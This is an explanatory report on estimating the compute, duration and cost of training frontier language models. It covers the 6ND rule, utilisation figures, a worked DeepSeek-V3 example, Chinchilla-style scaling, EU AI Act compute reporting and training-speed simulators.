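# Forecasting the Cost and Duration of Training Frontier Language Models

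## What a developer must decide before a training run

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its predictions depend on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set during training. The model predicts each next token in existing text, and the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to improve that prediction. A model small enough to run on a phone can have 3 billion parameters and still be trained on 11 trillion tokens. Frontier models, the most capable of their day, are far larger, and the companies that build them seldom publish their size.

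A training run is one continuous job in which hundreds or thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) or similar accelerator chips work in step for weeks or months, because a single chip would take too long. The developer commits much of the money before the run starts, when it reserves the chips, so it has to rely on estimates of how long the run will last, what it will cost and how good the model will be. If it underestimates the duration, the reservation ends before the model is fully trained, and if it overestimates, expensive chips sit idle.

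Researchers on a shared university cluster face this problem on a smaller scale. They need to estimate a job's running time before it starts so that they can request a time limit, choose hardware and budget compute, as *How Long Will My Language Model Run?* (Molakalapalli, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains. The paper also tested whether language models could make the estimate. On 16 text-generation jobs, the two open-weight models tested underestimated the running time by 90 to 99 per cent on average when given no examples.

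### From small experiments to release

Before committing to a large training run, developers compare designs and data mixtures by training smaller versions of the model, or the full-size model on a small fraction of the data. These comparisons are called ablations. The AI company Hugging Face used them to develop SmolLM3, an openly released 3-billion-parameter model small enough to run on a phone. According to the company's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), the team ran more than a hundred ablations, and its standard test, training a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens, took about a day and a half on eight chips.

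The next stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large corpus. This stage usually takes most of the chip time. Many developers end it with shorter phases on selected material, such as a "midtraining" phase with a lot of mathematics and code, and a phase on long documents to teach the model to handle long inputs. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant.

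In post-training, which follows pretraining, developers train the model on worked examples of good answers and on pairs of better and worse answers. They also apply reinforcement learning, in which software scores the model's attempts and updates the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. They test the model between stages and at the end, then release it.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, gives the calendar for one such sequence. The 32-billion-parameter model Olmo 3 Think took about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model, on a cluster of 1,024 H100s (Nvidia data-centre GPUs). Pretraining and its closing phases took about 47 of those days. Post-training took about nine, including trial runs at four different settings, half a day of evaluation and merging, and at least a day lost to instability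 during reinforcement learning. The 56 days exclude the research behind the recipe, which the team had worked out on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. After the release, the team continued its best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs and published the result as Olmo 3.1.

### The units, and how they fit together

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) needed to train a model, where one FLOP is one addition or multiplication. Developers calculate it from the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a small fraction of its parameters for each token, so only these active parameters count. For SmolLM3, training compute comes to about 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

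Manufacturers rate a chip by its peak speed in FLOP per second, but no chip sustains that speed in a real run. It waits for data from its own memory and for results from other chips, and some of the work does not divide evenly, as the research group Epoch AI explains in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. Model FLOP utilisation, or MFU, is the share of peak speed that goes into the operations the model requires. Ettinger and colleagues report an MFU of 41 per cent for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. An MFU figure is hard to interpret without knowing which peak speed was used to calculate it. Hugging Face planned SmolLM3 assuming an MFU of 30 per cent and a peak of 720 trillion FLOP per second for an H100, whereas a worked example in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) uses a peak of 989 trillion for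 the same chip. With the higher peak, Hugging Face's assumed MFU would be 22 per cent.

Time has two units as well. A GPU-hour is one chip in use for one hour. Wall-clock time is the calendar time a run takes from start to finish, stoppages included. A simple identity joins them:

GPU-hours = number of chips × hours of use

Suppose training a model takes 2.4 million GPU-hours. A developer with 1,000 GPUs would need 2,400 hours, or 100 days, while one with 10,000 would need ten days. At $2 per GPU-hour, either run would cost $4.8 million. In practice, using ten times as many GPUs cuts the time by less than a factor of ten, because GPUs spend part of their time passing results to one another, and that share tends to grow with the cluster.

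The length of a run is the number of training steps multiplied by the time each step takes. In each step, the model processes a batch of text and the software updates the parameters once. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports 50,863 steps at about 0.70 seconds each for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, which comes to about 9.9 hours. The job ran on 80 chips, so it used about 790 GPU-hours.

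Before a long training run, a developer must check which hours the GPU-hour total includes. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open Swiss model with 70 billion parameters, puts the main run at around 6 million GPU-hours, excluding failures, downtime and early performance problems. Spread over 4,096 chips, that is 61 days. The report estimates that a realistic run on the same number of chips, overheads included, would take about 90 days, so anyone who booked the cluster using the first figure would have been a month short.

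### What rests on the estimate

Hugging Face says a developer should first decide whether to train a model at all. It recommends spending a few days building on an existing open model and training a new one only if that falls short.

A developer that decides to train a model must choose its size and the amount of training data. Sometimes the intended use determines the size, as it did for SmolLM3, which had to fit on a phone. Other developers start from the chips they have. A team with 100 H100s for three months has about 216,000 GPU-hours, somewhat less than SmolLM3's main run used, and can calculate the largest model and dataset that this allows. Hugging Face warns that starting from the available chips is likely to produce a model that nobody uses.

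How many chips to reserve depends on the developer's target date. Hugging Face wanted to finish pretraining SmolLM3 in four weeks. It calculated from the compute and the assumed speed that it needed 379 H100s. It secured 384, which also suited its parallel configuration (how it planned to divide the model and the data among the chips).

The developer must then buy or rent those chips. Buying makes sense for an organisation that can keep them busy after the run, but it leaves the owner with ageing hardware. A developer that rents can multiply the forecast GPU-hours by an hourly price, but the price has to match the chip. Ettinger and colleagues convert their 56 days into $2.75 million at $2 per H100-hour. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) uses $14.208 per hour for a B200, a newer and faster Nvidia chip, from Amazon's price list for reserved blocks of capacity. A B200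 finishes the same work in fewer hours, so applying one chip's price to a GPU-hour forecast for the other would give a badly wrong cost. A budget may also have to cover chips that the run is not using. The Olmo figure includes all 1,024 chips for all 56 days, although the first nine and a half days of pretraining used only 512 of them.

A developer must also choose when to start, because chips and methods improve every year and a later run can overtake an earlier one. The release date is another choice, and total GPU-hours are a poor guide to it. *EngGPT2* (2026), the technical report on an open model, reports about 235,000 GPU-hours of pretraining over about 23 days. Post-training used about 4,000 GPU-hours, under 2 per cent of the total, but still took around ten days. Leaving it out would barely change the compute budget but would set the planned release about a week and a half too early.

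For the largest models sold in the European Union, the estimate also has a legal use. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross that line. Because a developer allocates its computing resources in advance, the European Commission expects it to estimate the total before the large pretraining run begins, to within 30 per cent, and to write down its assumptions. The guidelines are not binding, but the Act's rules on AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, as Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026)

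### Forecasts from inside, reconstructions from outside

The 30 per cent margin is a tolerance and does not measure how accurate developers' forecasts are. It does suggest how accurately the Commission thinks a developer can forecast with full knowledge of its own plans. The developer knows the model's design, the number of tokens and the type of chip, and it can time a few steps on the real cluster, but it cannot know what will go wrong during the run.

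Hugging Face planned to train SmolLM3 in four weeks on 384 chips, or about 258,000 GPU-hours, with some allowance for failures. The main run took 30 days and 276,480 GPU-hours, 7 per cent more than planned. But a fault that appeared only at full scale had forced the team to restart after 1 trillion tokens. Hugging Face counts the restart and debugging separately, at 46,080 GPU-hours, and including them brings the overrun to 25 per cent. This is weak evidence about frontier developers, who almost never publish their forecasts, because SmolLM3 is a single small model and Hugging Face published its forecast only after the run was over.

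An outsider, by contrast, has to reconstruct the run afterwards from whatever the developer chose to disclose. For MobileLLM-R1, another small model, the developers reported using 128 GPUs without naming the type, and they gave the length of each phase only as a range: two phases of four to five days and two of one to two days. *Puro-2B* (2026), a report on a rival model, calculates a total of 30,720 to 43,008 GPU-hours from these figures and takes the chip type from an earlier paper on MobileLLM-R1's model series. The upper figure is 40 per cent above the lower one, even though the developers disclosed quite a lot.

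Epoch AI estimates training compute for hundreds of models in its public database. Its methods page, *Estimation*, describes three ways to do this. Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the model's design and training data. Analysts can also multiply the number of chips by the training time and the speed of each chip, usually with a guess at utilisation, which is typically between 30 and 50 per cent in large runs. When neither method is possible, they can compare the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. Epoch AI grades each estimate by its margin of error at 90 per cent confidence, which is a factor of 3 either way for "Confident", 10 for "Likely" and 31 for "Speculative". Its figure for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, is "Speculative" because the training time and hardware come from secondhand reports.

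Bands that wide are good enough to rank models across several orders of magnitude of compute and to follow a trend over many years, but they are of little use for estimating how long a run took. Even an uncertainty of a factor of 3 is too large to distinguish a two-month run from a four-month run on the same chips. Most published figures for closed models are outside estimates of this kind, and figures that developers disclose deserve much more weight.

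Each kind of evidence covers a different part of the problem. GPU-hours can be calculated from model size and token count, but the calculation also needs a figure for utilisation. Simulators estimate utilisation for a given model and cluster before anyone has booked the chips. Small trial runs help predict how good the large model will be, but are little help in predicting when it will be ready. Records of finished runs, mostly from developers that release their models openly, show the effect of breakdowns and restarts. Company accounts include spending that no single run reveals, but rarely divide it by model. An economic model of when to start can show whether a change in chip prices or methods favours starting earlier or later, under assumptions that the modeller picks. Release histories give the interval between products, which reflects testing, commercial timing and waiting for hardware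 as well as training.

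## From model size and data to days and dollars

A developer that has settled on a model size and an amount of text can estimate the training compute in one line:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters each token passes through, and D is the number of tokens the model processes, including repeats. In one of the European Commission's worked examples, a model was trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion.

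### Where the 6 comes from

Most of a language model's parameters are in matrices, which are large grids of numbers. To process a token, the chip turns it into a list of numbers and multiplies that list by one matrix after another to produce a prediction. In this forward pass, the chip uses each parameter in one multiplication and adds the result to a running total, so it performs two FLOP per parameter per token. A matrix with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million parameters and needs about 2 million FLOP for each token.

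The training software then compares the prediction with the real next token and works back through the layers to find how each parameter contributed to the error. This backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward pass. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives the ratio from two results that the chip must compute for each matrix. The first is how the error changes with each parameter, which the software uses to adjust that parameter. The second is how the error changes with each input to the matrix, which the software uses to continue the calculation in the previous layer. Each requires a matrix multiplication as large as the one in the forward pass. If B tokens pass through a matrix with P inputs and M outputs, the forward pass takes 2BPM FLOP and the backward pass takes 4BPM. The matrix has P × M parameters,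 so the total is 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

The count treats a multiplication and an addition as two operations, as manufacturers do when they state a chip's peak speed. Epoch AI warns that some measuring tools count the pair as one, because chips usually do both in a single instruction. Dividing a count from one of these tools by the manufacturer's speed gives half the true training time.

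For a mixture-of-experts model, N has to count only the active parameters. Such a model replaces one large block in a layer with many smaller "experts", and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. The other experts do no arithmetic for that token in either pass. DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek released openly in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. In most of its layers, every token goes to one shared expert and eight of 256 others. Using 671 billion in the formula would overstate the compute by a factor of 18 and place the model well above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, when its real total is about a third of that threshold.

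### What the rule leaves out

The formula counts only work that involves parameters. A language model also compares each token with the tokens before it, a step known as attention, and the comparisons themselves use no parameters. Their cost per token grows with the length of the text. For a model of standard proportions, *How To Scale Your Model* puts the extra work at

extra share = text length ÷ (8 × model width)

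where the width is the length of the list of numbers that represents a token. A model with a width of 8,000 that trains on passages of 4,000 tokens does about 6 per cent more work than the rule predicts. At 64,000 tokens, attention costs as much as everything else combined.

The rule can also overestimate compute, because some parameters are not used in arithmetic. The embedding table converts tokens into lists of numbers by looking them up. This matters in small models. The original transformer of 2017 had 213 million parameters, about 62 million of them in embedding tables. The rule gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for its training, while Epoch AI counted layer by layer and got 7.0 × 10¹⁸.

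*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives counts of training operations per token for larger models, based on passages of 4,096 tokens. Zhao and most of the co-authors worked on the model at DeepSeek. The table compares their counts with those from the rule.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Rule (6N), billion FLOP | Zhao and colleagues' count, billion FLOP | Difference |
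|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 21 billion | 126 | 155 | +23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 222 | 250 | +13% |
| Qwen-72B | 72 billion | 432 | 394 | −9% |
| Llama 405B | 405 billion | 2,430 | 2,448 | +1% |

The rule is nearly exact for the largest dense model, one that uses all its parameters for every token. It underestimates the work for the two mixture-of-experts models, mainly because routing reduces only the experts' work, so attention becomes a larger share of the total. The textbook formula also underestimates the extra work here. DeepSeek-V3 has a width of about 7,000, so the formula predicts 7 per cent, about half the real figure. The Qwen count is odd because an embedding table is far too small a part of a 72-billion-parameter model to explain a 9 per cent gap.

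The omission is serious for long documents. In DeepSeek-V3, attention takes roughly 30 billion FLOP per token at a length of 4,096 tokens, so at eight times that length it would take about 240 billion, more than the rule's entire estimate. A developer that plans a final training phase on long documents should therefore estimate the cost of that phase separately.

The rule also ignores recomputation. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, which take a lot of memory to store. *How To Scale Your Model* gives an example with 64 layers, a width of 8,192 and 4 million tokens per step, in which storing everything would take 84 terabytes, the entire memory of about a thousand 80-gigabyte chips. Developers therefore store some of the results and recalculate the rest during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass would add 2 FLOP per parameter to the original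 6, a third more work. MFU excludes this extra work, so recomputation lowers MFU and leaves the FLOP total unchanged.

The European Commission also excludes recomputation, safety tests and failed experiments from the compute total it asks developers to report. It includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data for training. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, all 100 count. The legal total can therefore be lower or higher than the compute on the bill, because a developer pays for recomputation and failed experiments but may have generated the synthetic data long before the run.

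### From FLOP to GPU-hours

Three more lines turn training compute into time and money:

GPU-hours = C ÷ (peak FLOP per second × MFU × 3,600)

days = GPU-hours ÷ (number of chips × 24)

cost = GPU-hours × hourly price

The 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, writes the same relation as compute = speed × time, where speed is the chips' actual combined speed. The formula can also be used to calculate compute from training time. The Commission estimates one model's training compute at 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, based on 370,000 H100-hours and an assumed MFU of 50 per cent.

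A developer with a deadline can calculate how many GPUs it needs, as Hugging Face did for SmolLM3. Training the model requires 1.98 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 255,000 GPU-hours at the speed the company assumed. Finishing in four weeks (672 hours) therefore requires about 379 GPUs.

### DeepSeek-V3, step by step

DeepSeek-V3 is a good test because DeepSeek disclosed every input and the result. The company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with US export rules. The H800 has slower links between chips but the same peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second in BF16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits.

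Each token needs 6 × 37 billion = 222 billion FLOP, so 14.8 trillion tokens need 3.29 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At an MFU of 0.35, one chip does about 1.25 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so the run needs 2.64 million GPU-hours. The cluster supplies 2,048 × 24 = 49,152 GPU-hours a day, so training takes 54 days. At $2 per GPU-hour, the run costs $5.3 million.

| | GPU-hours | Days on 2,048 chips | Cost at $2 an hour |
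|---|---|---|---|
| MFU 0.25 | 3.69 million | 75 | $7.4 million |
| MFU 0.35 | 2.64 million | 54 | $5.3 million |
| MFU 0.45 | 2.05 million | 42 | $4.1 million |
| Pretraining as DeepSeek reported it | 2.664 million | 54 | $5.3 million |

The middle estimate is within 1 per cent of the reported hours, but only because two errors cancel. The rule leaves out about 11 per cent of the operations that Zhao and colleagues count, and the assumed utilisation of 0.35 is about 10 per cent lower than they measured.

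DeepSeek's total for the model is higher, at 2.788 million GPU-hours, or $5.576 million at the same assumed price. *LM-SimBench* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure to show why developers cannot test many setups at full scale. Of the additional 124,000 hours, about 5,000 went to post-training and the rest to the phase on long documents. The total covers the official training run but not the research and experiments before it.

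Zhao and colleagues also give the cluster's speed, 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes 54.3 days and 2.67 million GPU-hours, which matches the reported figure almost exactly. Either the run lost very little time to breakdowns or DeepSeek calculated the reported hours from the training speed. A developer budgeting from this figure would need to add time for stoppages.

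### One run, three utilisation figures

Published MFU figures depend on how the developer counted the operations. A token can draw only on tokens that came before it, so half of the possible comparisons between tokens are unnecessary, but some training software counts them anyway. For the same run, Zhao and colleagues report an MFU of 38.9 per cent when counting half the comparisons and 43.7 per cent when counting all of them. Calculating the run's MFU with the 6ND rule, which leaves out these comparisons entirely, gives 34.6 per cent.

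A planner who combined the published MFU of 43.7 per cent with the 6ND rule would forecast 2.11 million GPU-hours, or 43 days for a run that took 54. The forecast would be too low because the published MFU was calculated from a larger count of operations than 6ND gives. An MFU from another project is safe to use only with that project's method of counting operations.

The number format can cause a bigger error. DeepSeek did most of the heavy matrix multiplication in FP8, which stores a number in 8 bits, and the rest in more precise formats. The H800's peak speed in FP8 is about 1,979 trillion FLOP per second, twice its BF16 peak. Zhao and colleagues report an MFU of 38.9 per cent against the BF16 peak, which would be 19.5 per cent against the FP8 peak. Neither peak fits a run that mixes formats. With enough of the work in FP8, MFU against the BF16 peak could in principle exceed 100 per cent.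 A planner who used the FP8 peak and an ordinary MFU of 0.35 would forecast 1.32 million GPU-hours, half of what DeepSeek used.

FP8 does not double the speed of a run, because arithmetic takes up only part of the time. Numbers with so few bits need constant rescaling, and on these chips that means moving partial results from the fast matrix units to slower general-purpose ones. Up to 20 of the processor blocks on each H800 were also unavailable for calculation because they handled network traffic during training. Each training step took 19.9 seconds, and chips spent about two of those seconds idle, waiting for work from other chips. Updating the parameters took only 0.3 seconds, so the 6ND rule can ignore it.

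For legal purposes, the European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, and Epoch AI does the same in its database. This keeps FLOP totals comparable between models, but a total alone doesn't show how long the chips ran.

### Which input decides the error

The formulas only multiply and divide, so an error in an input carries straight through to the result. If MFU is 10 per cent lower than planned, the run takes 11 per cent longer. The uncertainty of a forecast therefore depends on how far off each input could be before the run starts. The table varies one input at a time around the DeepSeek-V3 estimate at an MFU of 0.35. The MFU range is the one Epoch AI considers typical of large runs, and the ranges for tokens and price are illustrative.

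| Input | Range | GPU-hours, million | Cost, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFU | 0.50 to 0.30 | 1.85 to 3.08 | 3.7 to 6.2 |
| Peak speed | FP8 or BF16 | 1.32 or 2.64 | 2.6 or 5.3 |
| Operations per token | 222 to 250 billion | 2.64 to 2.97 | 5.3 to 5.9 |
| Tokens | 10% fewer to 10% more | 2.37 to 2.90 | 4.7 to 5.8 |
| Hourly price | $2 to $3 | 2.64 | 5.3 to 7.9 |

For a developer, MFU is the largest uncertainty about time. The developer sets the number of tokens itself and can stop early if money runs out. It also knows which number format it will use, so it can avoid confusing the two formats' peak speeds. But it doesn't know how much of the faster format's advantage it will get in practice, which makes MFU uncertain. Past results narrow the range only a little. The published figures that Epoch AI collected from older models run from 25 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-3 to 56.5 per cent for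 Google's LaMDA. A developer can get a better estimate by timing a few training steps on the real cluster or, before it has one, by using a simulator.

The price per GPU-hour doesn't change how long training takes, but until the developer has signed a contract, it can affect the budget more than MFU does. Each extra 50 cents per GPU-hour would have added $1.4 million to DeepSeek's total.

An outsider usually has to guess the number of active parameters and training tokens as well. Even when the chip and training time are known, the compute estimate can be very uncertain. MedBERT, a medical language model, trained for one week on a single chip of known type, but its developers did not state the number format. Epoch AI notes that the choice of format alone could change the estimate by a factor of four.

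The EU's 30 per cent tolerance is easier to meet than it looks because it applies to FLOP, not hours. A developer can estimate FLOP from the size of the model and the number of tokens, both of which it knows. The tolerance would cover DeepSeek-V3's 13 per cent discrepancy, but not the uncertainty in a forecast of the same run's duration if MFU could be anywhere between 0.30 and 0.50.

### How large a model, and how much text

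Because training compute depends on the product of N and D, a fixed budget allows either a large model trained on little data or a small one trained on a lot. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI fitted a scaling law that favoured large models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, attributes this to their method, which extrapolated from the early part of training runs, while the models were still improving. GPT-3 and Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, were trained on only one or two tokens per parameter.

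Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned that advice. The team, also at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In one set of experiments they held the size fixed and varied the data, and in another they held the compute fixed and varied the size. They described the results with a formula for the pretraining loss L, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text:

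L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

E is the loss that no amount of training can remove. The second term is the penalty for too small a model, and the third is the penalty for too little text. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the experiments, and α and β set how fast each penalty shrinks. With 6ND fixed, a larger model must be trained on less text, so the second term falls and the third rises. The loss is lowest when shifting a little compute from size to data would raise the second term by as much as it lowers the third. The best N therefore grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)), and the best D in proportion to C^(α/(α+β)).

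Hoffmann and colleagues found the two exponents to be about equal, so model size and data should both grow with the square root of compute. With ten times the compute, the model should be about 3.2 times as large and train on 3.2 times as much text. Their results imply about 20 tokens per parameter. If D = 20N, training compute is 120N², so N is the square root of C ÷ 120.

To test the result, they trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher. It had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, it scored 67.5 per cent, more than 7 points above Gopher.

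Later work supports growing model size and data in equal proportion more firmly than it supports the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, notes that other groups found the same proportional growth but that better data lowers the best ratio. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) found 20 to be nearly optimal on a different public dataset. It also found that the penalty for departing from the best ratio barely changes with scale, so a developer can measure the penalty on small models before deciding how far to depart from that ratio.

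Developers now depart from it a long way, because the 2022 result minimises the cost of training alone. Once people use the model, every token it reads or writes needs another forward pass, at about 2N FLOP. If the model handles S tokens over its working life, the compute for training and use together is

6ND + 2NS

The two terms are equal when S is three times D, which for DeepSeek-V3 is about 44 trillion tokens. Beyond that point, use has taken more compute than training did. A smaller N reduces both terms, and extra training data can make up for some of the lost quality. Hoffmann and colleagues had already pointed out that a smaller model takes less compute to run and adapt, and *EfficientLLM* (2025) lists faster responses as a further benefit.

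With DeepSeek-V3's training compute, the 20-to-1 rule would give a dense model of about 165 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. That model would need more than four times as much compute per token as DeepSeek-V3, which was trained on 400 tokens per active parameter. The comparison is loose because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their rule to dense models.

Small models are trained on far more tokens per parameter. The European Commission's examples include one with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, or 60,000 tokens per parameter. The same compute would have trained a 33-billion-parameter model at the 20-to-1 ratio. That model would almost certainly have been better, but it would have been too large for a phone and needed 55 times as much compute to process each token.

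The number of training tokens per parameter has a large effect on the length of a run. At 20 tokens per parameter, SmolLM3 would have needed 60 billion tokens, which its 384 chips could have processed in about four hours. Hugging Face trained it on 11 trillion, and the main run took 30 days.

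## Simulators that predict training speed

The GPU-hours formula requires a figure for MFU, which depends on how the developer divides the model among the chips, so a developer cannot assume a typical value. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Fine-Grained GPU Performance Modeling for Distributed Deep Learning of LLM*, timed a 20-billion-parameter model on 128 A100s, the Nvidia generation before the H100. The fastest step took 9.2 seconds in one parallel configuration and 42.5 seconds in another that used the same chips and the same amount of text per step. The 6ND rule, with a peak of 312 trillion FLOP per second for each chip, gives an MFU of about 17 per cent for the first configuration and under 4 per cent for the second. The slow configuration split each matrix across eight chips, but each server held only four, so partial results had to cross the slower network between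 servers several times in every layer.

Smaller differences also add up over a long run. *vTrain* (Bang, Choi and colleagues, 2023) calculates that training GPT-3 on 1,024 A100s takes eight days longer at 40 per cent utilisation than at 50 per cent. At $5 per GPU-hour, the price the paper uses for another model, those eight days would cost about $1 million.

A simulator predicts the step time of each configuration without running the job. Finding the fastest configuration through trials on the real cluster is expensive. According to *Charon* (2026), a paper on a simulator from the technology company ByteDance, testing one configuration at large scale can take hundreds of GPU-hours, and even a limited search can approach a million GPU-hours, more than a third of what DeepSeek-V3's official training used.

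### Five ways to divide the work

Large runs usually combine several of these methods:

- Data parallelism gives each group of chips a copy of the model and a different part of the batch, and the groups combine their corrections before they update the parameters.
- Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices across chips, which must then combine partial results within every layer.
- Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a run of consecutive layers and passes small portions of the batch from one group to the next.
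- Context parallelism splits long passages of text, so that each chip handles part of a passage.
- Expert parallelism places the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips and sends each token to the chips that hold its experts.

Developers also choose whether to use activation recomputation, which saves memory at the cost of extra arithmetic.

These choices interact. A pipeline, for example, leaves chips idle while it fills and empties. With *m* portions and *p* stages, a step takes *m* + *p* − 1 turns, and each chip works in *m* of them. With 16 portions, chips in a four-stage pipeline are idle for 3 of 19 turns (16 per cent), and chips in an eight-stage pipeline for 7 of 23 (30 per cent). Yet the faster configuration in Zhang and colleagues' comparison had eight stages and the slower one four. The longer pipeline let each matrix stay within one server, which saved far more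 time than the extra idling wasted.

### How a simulator calculates a step

The user describes the model, the cluster and the parallel configuration. The model description includes the number and width of the layers, the sequence length and the batch size. The cluster description covers the chips' speed and memory and the bandwidth of the links between them.

The simulator then divides the model as the configuration requires and assigns each piece to a chip. This determines which transfers stay inside a server and which cross the slower network. Next, the simulator lists every computation and transfer in one training step, records which operations must finish before each can start, and estimates how long each will take.

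A training step can take less time than the sum of these times, because chips work simultaneously and can often send data while they compute. During the backward pass, for instance, chips can start combining corrections for the last layers while still working on earlier ones. vTrain keeps a separate clock for each chip. An operation starts once everything it depends on has finished, and the chip's clock moves forward by the operation's duration. The step time is the latest clock reading at the end. If computation takes 10 seconds and transfers take 5, but 4 of those 5 seconds overlap with computation, the step takes 11 seconds instead of 15.

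Many simulators also estimate the peak memory used on each chip by adding up the space needed for parameters, gradients, optimizer states, and stored activations. The developer can then rule out configurations that would not fit and pick the fastest of the rest.

### Calculated and measured times

Simulators differ mainly in how they estimate the duration of each operation. Analytical tools calculate it from the hardware's specifications. Isaev, McDonald and colleagues (2023) built one such tool, Calculon, to help engineers design models and hardware together. A common analytical method, the roofline model, calculates how long the chip needs for the arithmetic and how long it needs to move the data to and from memory, and takes the longer of the two.

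Such formulas need no access to the chips, but they can miss how a particular program behaves. *Charon* compares the roofline method with a statistical model fitted to measurements. For FlashAttention-3, a program that performs the attention step, the average error was 32 per cent for the roofline method and 2 per cent for the fitted model.

vTrain uses measured times for computation. It runs each type of operation on a real GPU and records how long the underlying programs, called kernels, take. Because a language model stacks many identical layers, measuring one layer is enough. vTrain can then compare several thousand configurations within tens of minutes on one ordinary server.

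It also measures transfers within a server, but calculates those between servers with a formula from Nvidia:

t = (S ÷ B) × 2(n − 1) ÷ n

Here t is the time, S is the amount of data, B is the speed of the links and n is the number of chips that combine their results. With 10 gigabytes of data and links that carry 100 gigabytes per second, the formula gives 0.175 seconds for 8 chips and 0.2 seconds for 8,000, so it predicts almost no slowdown from using a much larger cluster. On a real network, fast chips wait for slow ones and separate groups of chips compete for the same switches. Bang and colleagues name both effects as sources of vTrain's error.

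Zhang and colleagues break training down further, into 22 kinds of operation, including transfers, and time each one separately at many sizes on the target machine. They then fit a statistical model to each kind to estimate times for sizes they did not measure. They combine the estimates into a step time using a formula for the pipeline's timeline. The predictions run on ordinary processors.

Hybrid simulators combine measurements with a detailed model of the hardware. *SimAI* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes one that the cloud provider Alibaba uses to plan clusters. It runs real training software on a single machine, with settings that describe the full cluster, and records the operations that the software issues. It takes computation times from a database of measurements on each type of chip. SimAI then uses parts of Nvidia's communication library to work out which chip sends data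 to which, and simulates the traffic packet by packet. This level of detail is slow to simulate, and an early version took more than 24 hours for a training step that 128 real GPUs complete in two seconds. Running the simulation on many processor threads later made it 23 times faster.

ASTRA-sim, an older open-source simulator, also has a detailed network model, and Dong and colleagues classify its second version as a hybrid. In Wang and colleagues' tests, its estimates of transfers within a server were off by an average of 75 per cent for A100s and 52 per cent for H100s, compared with 4 and 2 per cent for SimAI. But Wang and colleagues built SimAI and had to adapt ASTRA-sim to these workloads themselves, so their comparison is weak evidence of what an experienced ASTRA-sim user could achieve.

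Developers often need a forecast before they can get the chips. SimAI can scale A100 measurements to another Nvidia chip by the ratio of their computing or memory speeds, depending on which limits the operation. Its error for total computation time then rises from at most 3 per cent to between 13 and 15 per cent. *Forecasting GPU Performance for Deep Learning Training and Inference* (Lee, Phanishayee and Mahajan, 2024) describes a model trained on measurements from older GPUs to predict how fully a new one would be used. The average error was 8.9 per cent across GPUs and models, including some that were not in its training data. For training on four-GPU servers, the average error was 5.4 per cent, but the method does not cover clusters of several servers.

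### Tests against real training steps

Each team tests its simulator on its own models and machines, so the published errors are hard to compare. Dong and colleagues built LM-SimBench as a common test. It contains measurements from 348 parallel configurations of 23 model set-ups, all on Huawei's Ascend chips.

On six configurations of a 1.8-billion-parameter model, vTrain's predicted step times were off by 1.86 per cent on average and Calculon's by 8.88 per cent. Both tools identified the fastest configuration and the three fastest, so a developer who only wanted to choose a configuration could have used either. The difference matters more for forecasting duration, because errors of these sizes on a 60-day run come to about one day for vTrain and five days for Calculon.

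vTrain had the advantage of measurements from ten other configurations of the same model on the same kind of machine. In a separate test on eight configurations, its error was 2.08 per cent when Dong and colleagues calibrated it on ten runs that varied data, tensor and pipeline parallelism. With six runs that covered only the extremes of tensor parallelism, the error was 11.77 per cent. The broader set was also larger, so breadth may not explain the whole difference.

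Calculon did worse on other cases. It rejected 7 of 20 workable configurations of the small model because it overestimated their memory use, and its predicted step times for the other 13 were off by 16 per cent on average. For a 32-billion-parameter model, it predicted a step of 73.8 seconds, but the actual step took 112.2 seconds. At that rate, a run planned for 30 days would take 46. The version that Dong and colleagues used did not support that model's type of attention, and it also underestimated the main matrix calculations by 27 to 35 per cent.

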